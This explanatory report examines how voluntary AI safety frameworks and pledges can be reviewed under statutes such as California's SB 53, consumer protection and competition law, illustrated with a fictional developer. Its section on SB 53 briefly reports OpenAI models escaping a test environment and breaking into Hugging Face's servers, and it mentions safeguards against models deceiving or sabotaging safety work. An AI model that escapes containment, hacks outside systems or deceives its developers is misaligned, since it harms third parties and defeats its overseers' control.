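# When Voluntary AI Safety Frameworks Become Subject to Public Legal Review

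## What safety frameworks are and how the law can reach them

An AI safety framework is a document in which an AI developer says how it will test for, limit and respond to severe risks from its models. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines "severe" harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Twelve companies had published safety frameworks by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models.

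No law required the first safety frameworks. Companies wrote them on their own initiative or because they had promised governments that they would, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still describes itself as voluntary in its opening sentence. Often nobody outside the company can hold it to a voluntary framework, but courts and regulators do have several ways of examining voluntary promises. Which of these are available depends on what the company wrote, who read it and who else signed.

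### What a framework contains

Most frameworks are conditional plans. The developer names some dangerous abilities, tests its models for them, and says what it will do if a model has one.

The named abilities are capability thresholds. OpenAI sets two levels, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model is High in biology and chemistry if it gives a novice (anyone with a basic technical background) meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. It is Critical if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can carry out the whole engineering process through connected equipment without human intervention. Nine of the twelve companies in METR's comparison had thresholds of some kind, most often for biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research.

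Developers run tests, called evaluations, to find out whether a model has reached a threshold. For biological weapons, OpenAI tests what a model knows about five stages of making one, from the first idea to the release, including how to fix laboratory work that has gone wrong. The testers use a version of the model that almost never refuses on safety grounds, to measure what a determined attacker could get out of it. The company runs automated tests first, each with a warning score set in advance. If the results leave doubt, it can bring in experts to probe the model or commission laboratory studies.

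OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee, weighs all the evidence to decide whether the model has crossed the threshold, because no score settles the question by itself. The company's leadership can accept or reject the safeguards the group recommends, and a committee of the board oversees both. A commitment of the form "at threshold T we will do X" therefore depends on human judgement, and the people who make that judgement work for the company that would bear the cost of doing X.

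Crossing a threshold triggers safeguards. Some are meant to stop people from misusing a released model. Anthropic lists filters for dangerous content, controls on who can use the model without those filters, and bounties for outsiders who find a way past the filters. Other safeguards protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because a thief who copied them could run the model without any filter. All twelve companies described measures against misuse, and eleven described security for the weights.

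METR found nine companies whose safety frameworks set conditions for holding back a release and eight whose frameworks set conditions for halting development. OpenAI's rule for a Critical model is to halt further development until the company has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard.

That rule came into play in August 2026, when OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber abilities in Astra, a then unreleased model. It paused internal activities with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, and said the new controls would allow further development to continue safely. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* concluded that the model did meet the threshold. By late October, according to Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026),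 OpenAI was selling a cheaper model at the same level to ordinary paying subscribers, with the protections it had built for Astra. This outcome is unsurprising because the "halt" lasts only until the company has specified its safeguards.

A developer that pauses alone loses ground to its competitors. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* says the company's September 2026 pause in training and evaluating its most capable models came "at a real competitive cost". Some developers therefore make their commitments depend on what their rivals do. Anthropic commits to match or exceed its competitors' overall reduction of risk, and to delay development until it can, but only if it has strong evidence that every competitor with a comparably capable model can show that catastrophic risk is contained. OpenAI, by contrast, may relax its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model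 without comparable ones, provided that it judges that the overall risk would not rise meaningfully, publicly states that it is making the change, and stays more protective than the rival.

A pause can also be unrelated to a framework. In November 2026, Anthropic delayed the early training of its next model by six weeks, which its chief executive, Dario Amodei, described as proactive and not a response to any safety risk, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

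Every framework in METR's comparison also addresses how it can be amended, and companies amend their frameworks freely. Anthropic's policy went through nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in 2026. Anthropic's chief executive and a designated safety officer propose each change, the board approves it, and the company publishes the new text with a record of the differences no later than the day it takes effect. Some changes are small, but the February 2026 rewrite was large. Anthropic had previously committed to bring its models' risks down to acceptable levels whatever other developers did. Anthropic now says that it cannot commit alone to the standards it recommends for the whole industry. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, call the rewrite the most significant update the policy has had.

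Because companies revise their frameworks, anyone checking a company's conduct against its framework needs the version in force on the day of the conduct. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that a new version of OpenAI's framework was on the way, but the definition of Critical that Help Net Security explained in October came from the April 2025 version.

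Breaches can be mundane. In a review of its first year under the policy, Anthropic (2026) found that it had finished one round of tests three days after its own three-month deadline, and that some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. It judged the risk minimal and lengthened the interval to six months. A reviewer could identify the late tests by comparing their dates with the policy, without needing a theory of AI risk.

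### Where the frameworks came from

On 21 July 2023 the White House announced that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had agreed to a set of voluntary commitments. The full text, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), contains eight promises. The seven companies would have insiders and outsiders attack their models to find weaknesses (red-teaming), share information about risks, guard unreleased weights, reward people who report flaws, help users recognise AI-generated sound and images, and publish reports on what their models can and cannot do. The other two promises concern research on harms to society and the use of AI on problems such as climate change and cancer.

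Where the commitments mention particular models, they cover only those more powerful overall than anything on the market in July 2023. They set no capability thresholds and include no promise to pause. The companies intended them to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force, and the White House called them "only a first step" towards binding obligations. Eight more companies joined that September (White House, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2023).

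Thresholds first appeared in the companies' own documents. METR proposed the idea of a framework in 2023, Anthropic published the first version of its policy on 19 September of that year, and OpenAI followed in December. Governments then took up the idea at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, where sixteen companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments ("frontier" is the industry's word for the most capable models). Four more joined later. The text, which the policy database AGORA reproduces as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), obliged each signatory to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France, and to set thresholds in it beyond which a risk would be intolerable. In the extreme case, the signatories committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep the risk below those thresholds. They also agreed to tell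 the public if their approach changed, and why.

The Seoul text names no body to enforce any of this. The French summit took place in February 2025, and that December METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* still listed six signatories without a framework, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI.

Since then legislatures have borrowed from the voluntary documents. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS that covers developments to June 2026, compared six American state bills with the European Union's code of practice, the Seoul commitments and a proposal by Anthropic. All of them centre on a written safety framework, including California's SB 53, which has become law. Companies have responded by writing a second document. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to show how its practices meet Californian and European requirements, and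 kept the older framework for practices that go beyond them. Developers also still make voluntary pledges, such as the one Anthropic and several others signed with President Trump in September 2026. A developer may therefore have a voluntary framework, a compliance document and one or more joint pledges at once, and it matters a good deal which one a disputed sentence comes from.

### The legal vocabulary

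Public law governs the relation between the state and the people and companies under its authority. Private law governs claims between private parties, such as a customer's claim that a seller broke a contract. The two overlap because legislatures often let private persons sue under statutes that also protect the public. In the United States, for example, both the government and an injured business can bring a case under the competition statutes. In legal review, a court or regulator applies public law to examine a private commitment or conduct under it.

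A regulator is a public agency with the power to enforce particular laws. The most relevant American one here is the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces both consumer protection and competition law. It acts for the public and can sue without having suffered a loss itself. A private plaintiff is a person or company that sues for itself and usually has to show a loss of its own. The right to bring a particular claim is called standing, and if a plaintiff lacks it, the court will dismiss the claim without deciding who was right.

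News reports often fail to distinguish the stages of a case. In an investigation, an agency gathers documents and testimony, often in private, and may close the file without acting. A complaint is the formal document that opens a case. It gives the plaintiff's untested account of what the defendant did and which law that broke. The 2026 lawsuits against AI developers all began with a complaint. In an American court, the defendant can then ask the judge to dismiss the case. For that decision only, the judge assumes that the facts in the complaint are true and asks whether they would amount to a breach of the law, so a plaintiff who survives this step has not yet proved anything. A judgment is the court's decision on the claim, and many cases never get that far because the parties settle. In European competition cases, the European Commission instead both investigates and decides, and the company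 can then challenge the decision in the EU's courts.

A commitment can thus be open to legal review without being unlawful, and without anyone having broken it.

### What "voluntary" does and does not settle

When the White House commitments appeared, VentureBeat's *White House got AI firms to agree to voluntary safeguards* said that they "of course, are not enforceable". But a law firm's note from the same month, Davis Wright Tremaine's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023), warned that a company that broke its public commitments could face the FTC, which can act against unfair or deceptive business practices under Section 5 of the FTC Act.

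Both were partly right. No agency was responsible for enforcing the eight promises as such, and the companies had signed no contract with the public. But general law already applied to what companies say and do, even when they act voluntarily. A shop doesn't have to offer a money-back guarantee, but if it advertises one and then refuses refunds, it cannot defend itself by saying that the offer was voluntary. The legal effect of a voluntary promise depends on how definite the words were, who heard them, who acted on them, and whether competitors made the same promise together.

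A court will remedy a broken pledge only if someone can identify a legal rule that applies to it. A company that publishes a promise and drops it a year later has not, by that alone, done anything a court will remedy.

### Five routes to legal review

There are five main ways to find one, and they can serve as a checklist.

1. **Has a legislature made the framework binding?** Some statutes require large developers to publish a framework and then to follow it. Where one applies, a regulator can compare the company's conduct with the company's own text, and it does not matter whether the text misled anyone.
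2. **Is the framework a claim made to consumers?** If a company uses its safety promises to win or keep customers, a consumer protection agency can ask whether the promises were true and whether they were likely to mislead people about something that mattered to their choice.
3. **Did someone rely on it and lose?** A customer, investor or business partner may have acted on a statement because they believed it. If that cost them money, they may have a claim of their own.
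4. **Did rivals adopt it together?** Competition law restricts what competitors may agree among themselves, and an agreement to hold back a product can fall under it even when the motive is safety.
5. **Does its maker act as a public body?** Courts hold public bodies to duties, such as fair procedure, that private firms do not normally owe. Occasionally they apply those duties to a private organisation that makes rules for others.

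A "no" to one question leaves the other four open, and different sentences of a single framework can fall under different routes. The routes can also conflict. Under the first three, a company usually gets into trouble for failing to do what it said, while under the fourth it can get into trouble for doing it. For example, a joint promise to pause is most useful for safety when every signatory honours it, but that is also when it restrains competition most.

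### Example Labs

Abstract tests are hard to judge without facts, so this report applies each one to the same fictional company, Example Labs. The company has annual revenue of $3 billion. Two-fifths of that, or $1.2 billion, comes from five million subscribers in the United States who each pay $20 a month.

It has trained two models. Training Model One took 3×10<sup>26</sup> operations, or single steps of arithmetic, and training Model Two took 6×10<sup>25</sup>, a fifth as many. Lawmakers often use revenue and training operations to decide which companies and models a law covers. CSIS found that American bills tend to set higher thresholds than the European Union does.

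Example Labs has published a safety framework with four clauses:

1. "We test every model for help with biological weapons before release."
2. "We aim to lead the industry in safety."
3. "We will pause training at threshold T if the other leading developers do the same."
4. "We may amend this framework at any time."

All four clauses resemble commitments in real documents, though the differences in wording could matter. OpenAI runs its automated tests before deployment on every "covered" model, and its committee decides doubtful cases of what is covered; clause 1 has no such qualifier. Clause 2 is close to Anthropic's statement that it broadly expects to lead the industry in practices that reduce risk. Clause 3 resembles Anthropic's promise to delay development when competitors have strong safeguards, but Anthropic's promise depends on its own assessment of the evidence about those competitors,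 while clause 3 depends on what the other developers actually do. As for clause 4, Anthropic's board must approve any change to its policy, and the company must publish the new text by the day it takes effect. The Seoul signatories agreed to give public reasons when their approach changes, but Example Labs has not promised to give either notice or reasons.

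## Picking out the statements that can be tested

Most routes to legal review begin with a claim that a particular statement was untrue or a commitment was not kept. Frameworks mix testable statements with ones that nobody could disprove, often in the same paragraph. A reader can tell them apart by asking, for each one, what evidence would show it to be false.

| Kind of statement | Typical wording | What would prove it false |
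|---|---|---|
| Present fact | "We run these tests before each release" | One release without the tests |
| Firm promise | "We will publish the results within 30 days" | No results by day 31, or proof that the company never meant to publish them |
| Conditional promise | "If a model reaches the threshold, we will halt training" | Training that continues after a model has reached the threshold |
| Opinion | "We believe the remaining risk is low" | Proof that the company did not believe it, or lacked the basis a reader would assume |
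| Puffery | "We are deeply committed to safety" | Nothing in particular |

Many sentences need splitting before they can be tested. "We test for cyber risks and believe our safeguards are strong" contains a factual claim followed by an opinion, and the claim can be false even if the opinion is sincere.

American courts treat a promise as including a statement that the speaker intends to keep it. A company that never intended to keep its promise therefore misled people when it made it. If the company was sincere and later changed its mind, it broke the promise but did not necessarily make a false statement. A fraud claim over a broken promise usually requires proof that the company did not intend to keep it when it was made, whereas a contract or statute can require the company to perform regardless of its original intent.

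When a promise is conditional, it matters who decides whether the condition has been met. A promise that applies "if a model reaches the threshold" depends on a fact about the model, but one that applies "if we determine that a model has reached the threshold" takes effect only if the company makes that determination.

The last thing to check is which models a sentence covers. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that the July version of the 2023 White House commitments covered models more powerful than any then on the market, while the September version covered models more powerful than the signatory's own best. The promises were essentially the same, but a company's new model could fall under the September wording and outside the July wording.

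### Where courts draw the line between puffery and fact

Puffery is praise or aspiration too vague to prove true or false. Much of the American case law on corporate safety and compliance statements comes from lawsuits that investors brought after a scandal or disaster lowered a company's share price.

In *Singh v. Cigna* (2019), investors sued a health insurer after the government barred it from enrolling new Medicare customers because of serious failings. Cigna's code of ethics had stressed the importance of obeying the law, and its annual report had said that it had policies and procedures for complying with the rules. A federal appeals court in New York upheld the dismissal of the case. It called the code's language a textbook example of puffery and thought the statements about compliance were too generic for a reasonable investor to rely on. Cigna had also described the rules as complicated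 and said it expected to keep spending heavily on compliance, and the cautious tone of these statements helped its defense.

In the Massey Energy case, by contrast, a federal judge refused in 2012 to dismiss the investors' claim. An explosion at one of the company's West Virginia coal mines had killed 29 miners in 2010. Before that, Massey had repeatedly told investors that safety came first and that it led the industry, and it had published accident rates that looked better than the industry average. The investors alleged that the rates were wrong. "Safety comes first" would probably have been puffery by itself, but Massey had backed it with figures that someone could check.

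That same year, a federal court in Texas let investors in BP proceed with claims about the company's safety management system. BP had described the system as applying across its operations. The investors said it did not apply to rigs owned by contractors, such as the Deepwater Horizon, which exploded in 2010. The dispute was about the system's scope, and an AI developer could easily misstate the scope of its own framework with a word like "all" or "every".

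Massey and BP lost only at the stage where a judge assumes the plaintiffs' facts are true, but the three rulings are still useful for reading a safety framework. Cigna had policies, even if they worked badly, so its statement that it had them was hard to call false. "We have a process for assessing catastrophic risk" is the same kind of statement. A court can much more easily test a number, a date or a claim to cover every model. Consumer cases also distinguish puffery from fact, but they ask how a customer would understand the words.

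### When an opinion implies facts

Developers often put "we believe" in front of a claim about safety. The leading American ruling on the legal effect of this wording is *Omnicare* (2015). Omnicare, a pharmacy company, had told investors it believed its contracts were lawful, and the federal government later accused it of taking kickbacks from drug makers. The Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion is not a false statement merely because it turns out to be wrong.

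The Court left three ways for a company to be liable for a statement of opinion. First, the company may not have held the opinion. Second, the statement may contain a false factual claim, as when a company says "we believe our product is the safest because we test it every week" but doesn't test it weekly. Third, the company may have left out something about how it reached the opinion that conflicts with what a reasonable reader would assume. The Court's example was a company that says it believes its conduct is lawful without having consulted a lawyer, when a reader would expect the opinion to rest on more than a guess.

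But an opinion is not misleading just because the company knew of a fact that pointed the other way. Reasonable readers expect people inside a company to disagree sometimes. The plaintiff has to identify particular facts about the basis for the opinion that make the statement misleading.

*Omnicare* concerned the documents companies use to sell shares, though lower courts have applied its reasoning more widely. That reasoning fits AI frameworks well because the central finding in most of them, whether a model has reached a threshold, is a judgement. An outsider can rarely prove such a judgement wrong, but could prove that the company never ran the tests, or that its own testers had all reached the opposite conclusion. The records of how a developer reached its judgement are therefore more useful to a reviewer than a rival expert's view of the model.

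### What a right to amend excuses

An amendment clause lets a company change what it will do from now on, and makes it harder for anyone to argue that they expected the old promise to last. But a company that breaks its framework on 1 March cannot cure the breach by amending the text on 2 March. The clause also does not excuse a false statement of present fact, such as a company's claim that it tests every model when it skips some.

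The FTC dealt with a similar problem in 2004. Gateway Learning, which sold the *Hooked on Phonics* reading programme, had told customers that it would not share their personal information without their consent. It began renting the information to marketers and then rewrote its privacy policy to permit this. The old policy had allowed changes with notice. Gateway settled the FTC's allegations that applying the new policy to existing customers' information was unfair and that failing to give the notice was deceptive.

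The comparison with privacy policies is imperfect because customers hand over data under those policies and give up nothing comparable under a safety framework. The closest equivalent may be a customer who paid for a year in advance because of a safety promise that the company dropped in the second month.

If a company's right to amend is so broad that it can drop a commitment at any time without notice, a court may find that the commitment was never enforceable as a contract. That right is a weaker defense against a charge of deception, particularly if the company advertised the commitment prominently and put the right to amend on the last page.

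### The White House accord of September 2026

President Trump and six technology executives signed a one-page accord on 29 September 2026, subtitled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". The executives were OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the heads of five other companies: Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, Elon Musk of xAI, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Sundar Pichai of Google and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*, so nobody can hold Microsoft to the text.

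The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes most of the accord, including its four layers of controls and audits:

1. Internal controls monitor each model during training and deployment for dangers in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and ensure that models do not hack into systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
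3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and ensures that the company deals with what they reveal.

Most of the text around these layers is opinion, prediction or advice. The signatories "believe" that every company is responsible for developing its technology safely, an opinion nobody could disprove. They predict that the four layers will give customers and the public confidence in the technology, and they think it "may make sense" to turn the steps into law over time. According to the blog post *Incumbent Advantage*, the text is 308 words long and uses "should" throughout. "Should" expresses advice, so a signatory that never hired an auditor would have ignored its own advice without making a false statement.

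The last sentence is firmer. The signatories repeat that they believe the controls and audits are critical, then add that "each of our companies are committed to doing this". "This" can only mean implementing the controls and audits, so the sentence comes close to turning the four recommendations into promises. Zuckerberg read it that way in a public post, reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), where he wrote that the leaders of every major American lab "have committed to" the controls and audits. Meta would therefore have trouble arguing later that it had only offered advice.

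Even on this reading, much of the accord is hard to test. It sets no deadline, so a company without an auditor can say it is still looking for one. An article in the National Law Review notes that the text does not define who counts as an independent auditor, what the auditor must test or whether anyone must publish the results. The board committee is probably the easiest layer to check, because a company either has one or does not, though people could still dispute its members' independence.

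*Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding". He also suggested that a committee of about ten people would watch over it. "Morally binding" is not a legal category. In a contract dispute, the phrase would be evidence that the signatories did not mean to take on legal duties, but it has no bearing on whether a company's statements to its customers are true.

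Commentators disagree about the accord's legal force. The National Law Review article says it is not legally binding and has no penalties, no supervising agency and no legal consequence for a company that fails to comply. *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), a note by the law firm Baker Botts, also says it has no formal enforcement mechanism. But Londono (2026), writing for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argued in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* that making the commitments public could let the FTC act on them.

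Londono's reading is plausible, but publication alone would not be enough for such a case. The FTC would also need a statement that proved misleading and mattered to customers, and the accord contains one good candidate, its last sentence. The signatories wrote of building trust with "customers", which would help the agency because it suggests that they wanted customers to take notice. The FTC was already investigating AI companies for possible unfair or deceptive practices when the accord appeared, so that investigation is not evidence that the accord gave it new grounds to act.

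The companies' next statements may be easier to challenge. Because the accord does not require anyone to publish the audits, the public may have to take a company's word that it passed. A claim such as "Our independent auditor found that our controls work" would be a statement of present fact, and the auditor's report could prove it false.

### Scoring the commitments of 2023

To test the eight White House commitments together, Wang and colleagues divided them into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each with wording from the original text. They applied the indicators to 16 companies: the 15 that signed in 2023 and Apple, which signed in July 2024. A company earned a point if its own public documents through the end of 2024 showed it had done what the indicator described. Two of the researchers independently scored all 480 pairs of company and indicator, and the whole team settled disagreements.

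OpenAI scored highest, with 25 points out of 30, or 83%. Anthropic scored 80%, Google 77%, Microsoft 73%, and Amazon and Meta 67% each. IBM scored 53%, which was also the average for all sixteen companies, and none of the remaining nine scored higher. Apple scored lowest, at 13%, though it had signed only five months earlier, while the others had signed at least fifteen months earlier.

The differences between commitments were even larger. Companies averaged 92% on marking AI-generated sound and images, but half of them made no models that produce either and so earned most of those points automatically. The average for red-teaming was 35%. Security for model weights had the lowest average, given as 17% in the paper's summary and 23% in its detailed results. The two figures differ because Palantir has a score of zero in one place and full marks in the other.

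These scores measure public evidence. A zero means that the researchers found no adequate public document, not that the company broke its commitment. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything, and a company has good reason not to describe in detail how it guards its model weights. Nor does a point prove compliance, because it rests on the company's own account. The researchers also gave credit for a helpful step even where a company's other conduct worked against it. Meta earned the point for protecting children by working with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. A regulator with the power to demand internal documents might raise or lower many of the scores.

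The two scorers initially agreed on 76% of the combinations. The paper attributes the disagreements partly to uneven documentation and partly to ambiguous wording, such as the general commitment to "protecting children". If careful researchers could not agree on whether a company had kept such a promise, a court would probably struggle too.

### Sorting the clauses of Example Labs

Clause 1, "We test every model for help with biological weapons before release", is a statement of present fact and the most open to challenge of the four, because one untested release would disprove it. Suppose Example Labs skipped the tests on Model Two because Model One, which took five times as much computation to train, had already passed them. That might be a reasonable engineering decision, but the clause would still be false because it says "every model". The company would have more room to argue about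 what counts as a test, or whether a small update counts as a new model.

Clause 2, "We aim to lead the industry in safety", is puffery because there is no agreed ranking of developers by safety, and a company can aim to lead without succeeding. The clause would become riskier if Example Labs published it next to figures, as Massey did with its accident rates.

Clause 3 is a conditional promise: "We will pause training at threshold T if the other leading developers do the same." To show that Example Labs broke it, someone would have to prove that a model reached T, that the other leading developers paused, and that Example Labs kept training. The wording leaves open which developers count as leading and whether "do the same" means actually pausing or only promising to. If one obvious rival keeps training, Example Labs probably has no obligation to pause. But the clause could have been misleading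 from the start if the company never worked out what T was or never intended to pause.

Clause 4, "We may amend this framework at any time", contains no claim about safety. It allows Example Labs to delete clause 1 on Monday and release an untested model on Tuesday without contradicting the framework. Even with clause 4, Example Labs would contradict the framework if it released the model before deleting clause 1. It would also be telling new subscribers something false if clause 1 were still on the page where they sign up.

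## Checking whether a statute has made the framework binding

A legislature can make a safety framework binding while leaving most of its content to the developer. The statute requires the developer to write a framework, publish it and follow it. American food law has long worked similarly. Seafood processors must write and follow their own plans for controlling hazards such as bacteria, and Food and Drug Administration inspectors check the plans and the records.

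A law of this kind applies to Example Labs' promise of biological tests only if it covers both the company and the particular model, and it can easily cover one without the other.

### Who and what California's SB 53 covers

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. In the opening of the act, available in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the legislature found that the major developers had already made published frameworks an industry best practice, but that not all of them reported consistently or fully enough to protect the public.

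The Act defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for good results) or other material change that the developer makes to an earlier model. A company that has trained or started to train a frontier model is a frontier developer. It is a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

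Only large frontier developers are required to have a framework. Smaller frontier developers must still publish basic facts about each new frontier model and report serious incidents, though the Act's penalty clause mentions only large developers.

Earlier drafts of the bill went further. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly's privacy committee, the legislature raised the revenue threshold from $100 million, dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, and removed the Attorney General's power to change by regulation which developers the law covers. The state's Department of Technology will instead recommend changes to the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, but only the legislature can change the 10<sup>26</sup> threshold.

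### What a covered company must do with its own text

The central duty requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework for its frontier models. The framework has to describe how the company approaches ten subjects, including the thresholds it uses to identify dangerous capabilities, the safeguards it applies when a model reaches a threshold, its use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased weights, and the risks of using its own models internally.

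The Act doesn't set the thresholds or specify how strong the safeguards must be. It addresses catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades control.

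A developer with a cautious and detailed framework takes on more legal duties than a rival with a vague one. This gives companies a reason to write less, or to put their more ambitious promises in a separate document. OpenAI already has two documents, and a reviewer would have to establish which is the framework the Act requires. A promise made only in the other document may still matter under consumer law, but the Act's duty to comply might not cover it.

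A large developer must also publish a report when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report must summarise the developer's risk assessments under the framework, their results, and the role of outside evaluators. These reports make the framework easier to enforce because they commit the company to an account of what it did for a particular model. The developer sends summaries of the risks from internal use to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months, and the public has no right to see them.

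**Amendments.** A company may change its framework and must review it at least once a year. If a change is material, the company must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. The Act doesn't require notice before the change takes effect, so for up to a month the public could be reading a framework that the company no longer follows. Anthropic's own rule is stricter and requires same-day publication. The 30-day rule also makes the date of an internal decision important evidence. A company that says it amended its framework before it skipped a test should be able to produce a record of the earlier amendment.

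**False statements.** A large developer breaks the Act if it makes a materially false or misleading statement about whether it has implemented or complied with its framework. This is separate from the duty to comply, so a company that skips a test its framework requires and then reports that it ran the test breaks two rules. The Act also forbids all frontier developers, large or small, to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their frontier models or how they manage it. It doesn't define "materially".

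The ban on false statements has an exception for statements that the company made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances. A sincere but careless statement is therefore not protected. The exception covers only statements, so a company that honestly misreads its framework and leaves out a safeguard has still failed to comply, although the penalty depends on how severe the violation was.

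A company can redact the documents it publishes to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the full version for five years. An outsider may be unable to tell whether a company has complied if the relevant threshold or test is redacted. The Attorney General could seek the full version in an investigation.

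**Enforcement.** Only the Attorney General can sue for the Act's civil penalties, which go up to $1 million per violation. A customer or rival who discovers a breach can report it, and the Act does not limit anyone's rights under other laws. The Act also protects employees responsible for assessing or managing serious risks if they tell the Attorney General about a suspected violation. These employees may be the most likely to prompt a case, since they know which tests the company ran.

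### The accusations against OpenAI

In the law's first months, a dispute arose over what a framework meant. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reported that a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex in February. OpenAI had rated the model High for cybersecurity, the first of its models to reach that level. The Midas Project said that under OpenAI's framework, this rating required safeguards against the model behaving deceptively or sabotaging safety work, and that OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place.

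OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a model combined High cyber ability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It said its tests showed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy and that its Safety Advisory Group agreed. The company conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified it in the safety report published with the model. It also said it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on substitute tests.

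Critics rejected both parts of the defense. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the wording did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously, and argued that OpenAI should have cleared up any ambiguity before the release.

The dispute over the wording matters more than the one over the tests. If the framework required the safeguards for every model rated High, a court would not need to decide how autonomous the model was, and OpenAI's good faith would not excuse the omission, because the good-faith exception covers only statements. If the framework required the safeguards only for autonomous models, the Attorney General would have to challenge the company's judgement about how autonomous this model was, which is much harder. SB 53 contains no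 rule for interpreting an ambiguous framework. If OpenAI's clarification changed what the framework required, it may also have been a material amendment that needed its own justification.

The Attorney General's office told Fortune it could not confirm or deny an investigation. The accusation has no publicly known outcome, so no court has said which reading is right.

In a more serious event that July, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. SB 53 requires developers to report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, but an official from that office said at a hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reported. Under the law's definition, stolen weights or a loss of control count only if they cause death or bodily injury, and other harm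 counts only if a catastrophic risk has come about. A model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls also counts, but only if the deception shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* concluded that the incident had not triggered California's law. That goes further than the official's remark, which was about reporting. An incident can be too small to report and still result from a company's failure to follow its framework. The framework also has to cover risks from internal use. To prove such a failure, the Attorney General would need to show that the models involved were above the compute threshold and that OpenAI had broken a specific commitment.

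By early October, Attorney General Rob Bonta had opened a formal investigation into the hack and subpoenaed OpenAI for information, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued on 16 November. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges, among other things, that OpenAI failed to comply with its own internal policies, but the laws cited in its caption are the state's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance statute. The Unfair Competition Law covers unlawful business practices, so Bonta could try to use a breach of SB 53 to support his claim under that law. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* noted that no court had yet ruled on any of the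 allegations.

### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed a first version in December 2025 and a heavily amended one on 27 March 2026. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes the amended act as close to California's law in many respects.

The largest difference is who administers the Act. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains that a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will do so and can make rules under it. The law firm Davis Polk notes that this office will enforce some of the duties of large developers and the state's Attorney General will enforce others. If the statute gives the office enough authority, its rules could fill in details that California's law leaves open, such as what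 an adequate framework must contain. New York also sets a shorter deadline for reporting serious incidents, 72 hours.

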